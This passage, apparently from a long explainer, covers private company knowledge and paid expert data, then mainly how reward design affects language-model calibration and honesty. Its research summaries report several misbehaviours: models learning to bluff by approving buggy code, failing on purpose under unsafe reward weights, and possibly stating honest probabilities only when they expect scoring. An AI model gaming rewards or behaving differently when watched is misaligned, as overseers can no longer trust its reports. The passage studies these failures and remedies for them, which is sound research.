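| Internal code | It could write a program that does the same job | Requirements that outsiders can't see |
| Customer records | No, but it could collect new records | Past events can't be observed again, and customers may not consent |

Secrecy often delays rediscovery but doesn't prevent it. In Collins's laser study, a British government laboratory and a French one built a more advanced version of the laser at most six months after the Canadians did. But rediscovery can waste a lot of work. Collins estimated that better cooperation over the electrodes alone could have saved one laboratory about six months and £2,000.

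The waste is much worse when experiments are slow. Suppose a company has tested 200 options and found that 195 fail. An automated laboratory working at A-Lab's rate could repeat all 200 tests in about ten days if the options were powders. Repeating 200 late-stage drug trials one after another, at more than three years each, would take over 600 years and would give patients treatments that the company already knew didn't work.

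#### Licences and work inside a company

The owner can instead license its knowledge. The Canadian laser laboratories sold patent rights to two firms and gave them engineers' drawings and continuing advice. The advice suggests that even a full set of documents may not have been enough. An AI developer that buys a company's manuals could face the same problem, because manuals may omit what the staff take for granted.

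Licensing is easiest when the owner already sells the material to the public. Amazon agreed in 2025 to license journalism from the New York Times. A manufacturer would risk more by licensing a secret recipe, which could lose its value if a competitor extracted it from a model. Deals for published writing are therefore weak evidence that companies will sell their most valuable internal records.

A company can also let a model work inside its own systems without giving the developer a copy of its data. The model can read manuals and records of past failures when it needs them. It may also get feedback from real results, such as whether a batch passes inspection. This would probably be the best way to combine private records with new experience. However, the model won't get better elsewhere unless the company lets the developer train on what the model learned there. The model could make the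 same mistake at ten companies if none of them shares its results.

### What developers pay experts to write

AI developers also pay people to turn their expertise into training material. Doctors, lawyers and programmers write example answers, criteria for grading a model's work, and tasks for it to practise on. Mercor, a company that recruits such experts, announced in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour.

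This spending is good evidence that developers still expect human expertise to improve their models. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that leading systems have outgrown human-generated data. But the models might still be able to learn the same things in other ways. A developer may pay an expert because that is quicker than letting a system learn from thousands of mistakes, or because it fears falling behind a competitor. Some of the money goes to tests that measure models without training them.

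An example answer bought from an expert shows a model what that expert did, while grading criteria apply the expert's judgement to many attempts. An environment can let a model discover something its designer didn't know, as long as the results come from a reliable check. Buying environments may therefore reduce how much human data a system needs later, even though people do the initial work.

High pay also doesn't guarantee that developers get experts' tacit knowledge. A surgeon who writes grading criteria can include only the signs of good work that come to mind. The tutoring experiment suggests that a record of the surgeon's decisions might contain more of what the surgeon knows, but hospitals and patients would have to agree to the recording.

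## How a system can calibrate claims it cannot check

An AI system that can't see a company's failed drug trials can still estimate how likely a new drug is to fail. Its estimates are calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true, and the same holds for other probabilities. To be useful, the system also has to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

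Claims that nobody has checked differ in what checking them would take:

- Some only need time. "Rentosertib will beat the placebo in its Phase III trial" should have an answer around December 2029.
- Some would cost a great deal. "This drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000" would take a trial with tens of thousands of people.
- Some can never be checked. "This patient would have recovered without the drug" is a claim about a patient who took it, and nobody can go back and withhold it.

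### Why right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing

Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, answering scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing would still have the higher average score if the chance were 1%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who bluff in exams because a blank scores nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the other gives only partial credit.

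Pretraining, by contrast, encourages calibration. Its loss, −log p, is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best average score only by stating its true probability. The GPT-4 base model was accordingly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but reinforcement learning made it less so.

A calibrated base model still makes things up. If it has no evidence about someone's birthday, it spreads its probability over many dates, but it has to pick one when it writes a sentence. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

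"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. For t = 75%, the penalty is 3, so an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, and one with an 80% chance earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

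Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by refusing every question. The researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Without a stated penalty, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the version that abstains lower.

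### When a checker can confirm only one of two answers

Tests can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when a model has to be rewarded for the answer that tests can't confirm. The model examines a Python function and judges it "correct" or "buggy". It always receives a reward of b for "correct", but it receives r for "buggy" only if it also supplies an input on which the function fails.

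If the function does have a bug and the model finds a working input with probability p, the honest verdict earns pr on average. The bluff, "correct", earns b. Training should therefore favour honesty when

pr / b > 1

One model found a working input 73.5% of the time. With r = 1 and b = 0.8, its average reward would be 0.735 for honesty and 0.8 for bluffing, so training would push it to approve buggy programs even though it can expose most of the bugs.

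Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles, code and school maths. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in habitual bluffing. Some runs with ratios slightly below 1 also avoided it, because practice raised p soon enough. At a ratio of 0.95 on one set of logic puzzles, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered. When the researchers replaced the checker with random rewards that had the same average at the start, honesty collapsed in all four runs, because getting better at the task no longer increased the reward.

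Increasing the reward for the honest verdict helps only up to a point. At a reward ratio of 3, the two code models had learned to call programs buggy too readily, and they recognised 45% and 52% of correct programs, compared with 80% and 74% before training.

The same rule applies to penalties for wrong answers, where "I don't know" is the safe choice. A model that gets 70% of maths problems right should refuse them all once the penalty exceeds 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. In practice, the model kept answering at a penalty of about 3 and had almost stopped answering at about 9. A penalty meant to discourage wild guesses can therefore teach a model to say "I don't know" to problems it would usually solve.

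In the logic puzzles, the model still represented the answer internally when it bluffed. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations. After the model had collapsed into bluffing, the classifier still ranked a random pair of true and false cases correctly 92% to 99% of the time. But its original cut-off no longer worked, so someone without labelled examples could have misread its scores.

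### A reward for honest probabilities

A better reward asks the model for an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between q and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the usual reward. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

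p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

Multiplying this out gives

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Its reward is then p², so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right receives 0.09 if the model states 30%, and 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27 if it states 90%.

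The Brier score doesn't work as the whole reward. Without the initial p, an honest 30% guess would earn −0.21, and a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% would earn 0. A model could then get a perfect score by saying something absurd and disowning it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which combinations are safe. If k is the weight on the Brier score, an honest answer earns

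p − kp(1 − p)

This reward rises steadily with p only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, the 30% guess earns −0.12, so failing on purpose is better. The logarithmic score is unsafe at any weight because its penalties have no limit, so an answer with a low enough chance of being right earns less than a deliberate failure. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with unsafe rewards learned to fail on purpose on some questions in ordinary datasets.

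Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave an error of 37 points. Adding the Brier term reduced it to 3 points, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%.

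The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Without this analysis, the error rose from 3 to 9 points. Adding it to the ordinary model lowered that model's error only from 37 to 34, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

#### Why models keep repeating a few numbers

Language models tend to state high confidence whatever the question. *Confidence Before Answering* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got 14% of maths problems right. Its calibration error was 77 points, which implies that its stated confidence averaged around 90%. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in long answers to science questions.

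Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain why the Brier reward only partly fixes this. Before training, three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts each confidence value in proportion to

how often the model states it × (its average reward − the overall average reward)

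If a model outputs "30%" as its confidence only once in 1,000 answers, training has almost no chance to reinforce that output, even if it would earn a high reward. The exploration limit therefore applies to confidence levels as well as solutions. In the experiment, training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy but did not make the model better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

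To fix this, they teach the model to use a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40% of the answers are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, so the average target is still 40%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level.

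*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads the model's confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens instead of a written number. Training can adjust these probabilities directly. A simpler method is to present the model's answer as if a user had written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were better calibrated when judging such answers, and that on school maths they were up to 19.5% more confident in answers framed as their own.

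### Learning from forecasts that events settle

A model can learn from its own predictions without anyone grading them. Weather models already learn this way, and a language model can do the same with elections, prices or court rulings. It states a probability, and once the outcome is known, the Brier score determines its reward.

A person or another model might use a news article to write a question such as "Will the central bank cut its main rate by 30 June?", with a closing date and a source that will settle it. To avoid waiting, trainers can use questions whose answers are already known, provided that the model has no access to the result. They can choose events from after the model's training data ends and supply only articles published before the question's date.

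Answers can leak in less obvious ways. A search engine may return an old page that somebody updated after the event. The choice of question can also reveal the answer. If the trainer writes questions from reports of what happened, "Will the finance minister resign in March?" will mostly appear when the minister did resign, and the model can learn to answer yes to any unusually specific question. The trainer can largely avoid this by writing questions from articles published before the event and keeping the many whose answer turns out to be no.

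The outcomes are also noisy. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% and another says 90%. The overconfident forecaster gets the better Brier score 70% of the time, because the event usually happens. Its score is worse by only 0.04 on average, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.18. It takes about 84 independent questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. If the questions all depend on the same election, a thousand of them may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent questions.

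Even so, the method has worked. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and news headlines. The model matched the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1 and was better calibrated.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best models on its benchmark, ForecastBench, had overtaken the general public but still trailed superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The models had Brier scores of about 0.10, compared with 0.08 for superforecasters (lower is better). A simple projection had models matching superforecasters in late 2026, so they may have caught up by now.

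Forecasting is limited as a source of training because most questions that settle soon enough to be useful are about the next few weeks or months. A good record on those questions is only indirect evidence that a system is well calibrated on claims about 2050, and even weaker evidence that it is well calibrated on what would have happened if a patient had not taken a drug.

### Checking that the probabilities fit together

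A system can detect some errors in its probabilities without knowing the answer. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1. "The drug works and is safe" can't be more probable than "the drug works". If only one of several answers can be right, their probabilities can't sum to more than 1.

Suppose a system gives 70% to "the drug works" and, asked separately, 50% to "the drug doesn't work". The two sum to 120%. Taking 10 points off each gives 60% and 40%, and this improves the total Brier score whichever is true:

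| | Stated: 70% and 50% | Corrected: 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The drug works | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| The drug doesn't work | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The correction needs no outside information, so a system can apply it even to claims that nobody will ever check. But the gain is small, because the correction only removes the contradiction. A system can be consistent while assigning 99% probability to a false claim and 1% to its negation, or while assigning 50% to every claim and its negation.

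Consistency checks are therefore more useful for detecting unreliable confidence than as a reward in training. Damani and colleagues had their model answer the same question several times and added up its confidence in the different answers. The totals were close to 1 on the kind of question it had trained on. They were often higher on unfamiliar kinds, although lower than those of a model trained without the Brier term. A developer could notice the high totals without an answer key and trust the model less on those questions. But training a model to produce the right totals could remove this warning sign without improving the answers, much as rewarding agreement between a model's own answers can reinforce a shared mistake.

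### A perfect record on the claims people can see

Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims and gives each an 80% chance of being true. People can check 900 of them, and 720 of those, or 80%, are true. They can't check the other 100, and only 50 of those are true.

The system's record on the visible claims is perfect, but its confidence in the hidden claims is 30 points too high. No amount of extra data about the visible claims would reveal this, and training wouldn't correct it because the hidden claims never produce a reward. Calibration carries over only if the hidden claims resemble the visible ones in whatever makes the system right or wrong, and there is good reason to expect that they often don't. People tend to check what is easy to check, and claims that are hard to check are often hard to get right for the same reasons. A subtle bug, for example, is harder to find by testing and also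 easier for a model to overlook.

A model might also behave differently when it expects its claims to be checked. The reward-seeking models described earlier changed their behaviour to suit what they believed about the grader. Such a model could state honest probabilities only when it expected them to be scored, and otherwise say whatever sounded impressive.

### Training on some questions and testing on others

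Researchers can measure part of this problem by training a model's confidence on one kind of question and testing it on another. The table gives calibration error in percentage points.

| Training | Error on familiar kinds | Error on other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| **Damani and colleagues, questions about paragraphs** | | |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37 | 46 |
| With Brier term | 3 | 21 |
| **Damani and colleagues, maths** | | |
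| Right-or-wrong reward | 26 | 49 |
| With Brier term | 10 | 25 |
| **Wang and colleagues, maths** | | |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 32 | 52 |
| With Brier term | 14 | 31 |
| With Brier term and a wider range of numbers first | 9 | 18 |

Some of the benefit carries over to other kinds of question, since the Brier term lowered the error on them in every case. But if a model is off by 3 points on the kinds of question it was trained on and by 21 on others, anyone who had seen only the first figure would badly underestimate its error on the others.

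Calibration can be worse on harder questions even within one subject. Wang and colleagues compared two sets of maths problems after training with the Brier term. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. People make a similar mistake. They are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) favours the explanation that people's confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so varies less than accuracy does. If the same is true of models, we should expect some overconfidence on the hardest questions even without any incentive to bluff.

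Other methods also transfer imperfectly to new kinds of task. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on maths to state their confidence before and after reasoning. This improved calibration on science and trivia questions but still left noticeable errors. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that separate models and classifiers trained to judge a model's answers did not consistently keep their advantage on code and factual questions. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that, for agents that carry out long tasks, calibration transferred best between tasks requiring similar thinking.

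*BaseCal* (2026) is an apparent exception. It adjusts a chat model's confidence using signals from its base model, which is usually better calibrated. It performed almost as well on unfamiliar datasets as on familiar ones, but all four datasets contained only factual questions, so the test was fairly easy.

Skill seems to transfer better than calibration. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that training models on easy questions improved their performance on hard questions 70% to 100% as much as training on hard questions did. The benefit began to shrink once the difficulty gap was large enough, and the paper warns that the result may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

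That warning applies to all these experiments. The "other kinds" of question still had answer keys, because measuring the error requires them. The experiments therefore show how calibration changes between one checkable subject and another, and the change may be larger for claims that people can't check.

### Partial remedies

#### Random audits

A developer can test a system's calibration on hidden claims by paying for a few expensive checks, as long as it chooses the claims at random. In the example with 100 hidden claims, about ten of 20 checked claims would typically be true, whereas 80% confidence predicts 16. If the system were calibrated, a result that bad would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so the 20 checks would expose an error that 900 cheaper checks had missed.

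Audits can also supply a reward. If a developer audits each claim with probability a, the average reward from the Brier method becomes

a × [p² − (q − p)²]

This is still highest when q = p, however small a is. The system therefore does best by reporting honest probabilities even for claims that nobody audits, provided it can't predict which claims will be audited. But it learns slowly when a is small. If a is 2%, only one claim in 50, on average, teaches it anything.

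Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more prone to miscalibration as it relies less on independent evidence, which is what audits supply.

#### Reference classes

Audits can't help with claims that are impossible to check, but the system can sometimes base its estimate on how often the outcome occurred in similar cases. Nobody can observe how a treated patient would have done without the drug. But if 40 of 100 similar patients recovered on a placebo in a randomised trial, 40% is a reasonable estimate of the patient's chance of recovering without it. The difficulty is deciding who counts as similar. If only 25% of the patients over 70 recovered on the placebo and this patient is 74, the better estimate may be 25%, although it comes from fewer people.

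A developer can also create a reference class by hiding known answers. For example, the developer could remove surviving historical documents from the training data, then ask the system about their contents to estimate how well it reconstructs lost ones. The estimate is only a guide, because surviving documents may differ from lost ones.

#### Wider uncertainty

A system can also move its probabilities towards a cautious default when a question is unlike those it has a record on. If w is the chance that its record applies, q its usual estimate and d the default, it could state

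wq + (1 − w)d

With w = 70%, q = 80% and d = 50%, this gives 71%. That is still too high for the 100 hidden claims, of which half were true, but it would lower the average Brier score by 0.046. If the original 80% had been right, the change would have raised the score by only 0.008. A modest adjustment can therefore reduce the harm from a large error while adding little error if the original estimate was right. The value of w is also a judgement that the system may have no way to check.

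#### Abstaining

Finally, a system can decline to answer. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model earned 1 for a correct answer or for admitting uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of questions about obscure facts, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. A model could earn the full reward by refusing every question, so something else in the training must have kept it answering. Rewarding abstention less than a correct answer avoids that problem. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" could substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

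A model that abstains below a fixed level of confidence still depends on that confidence being right. In the example with 1,000 claims, a model that stayed silent below 75% confidence would have stated all 100 of the hidden claims, including the 50 that were false.
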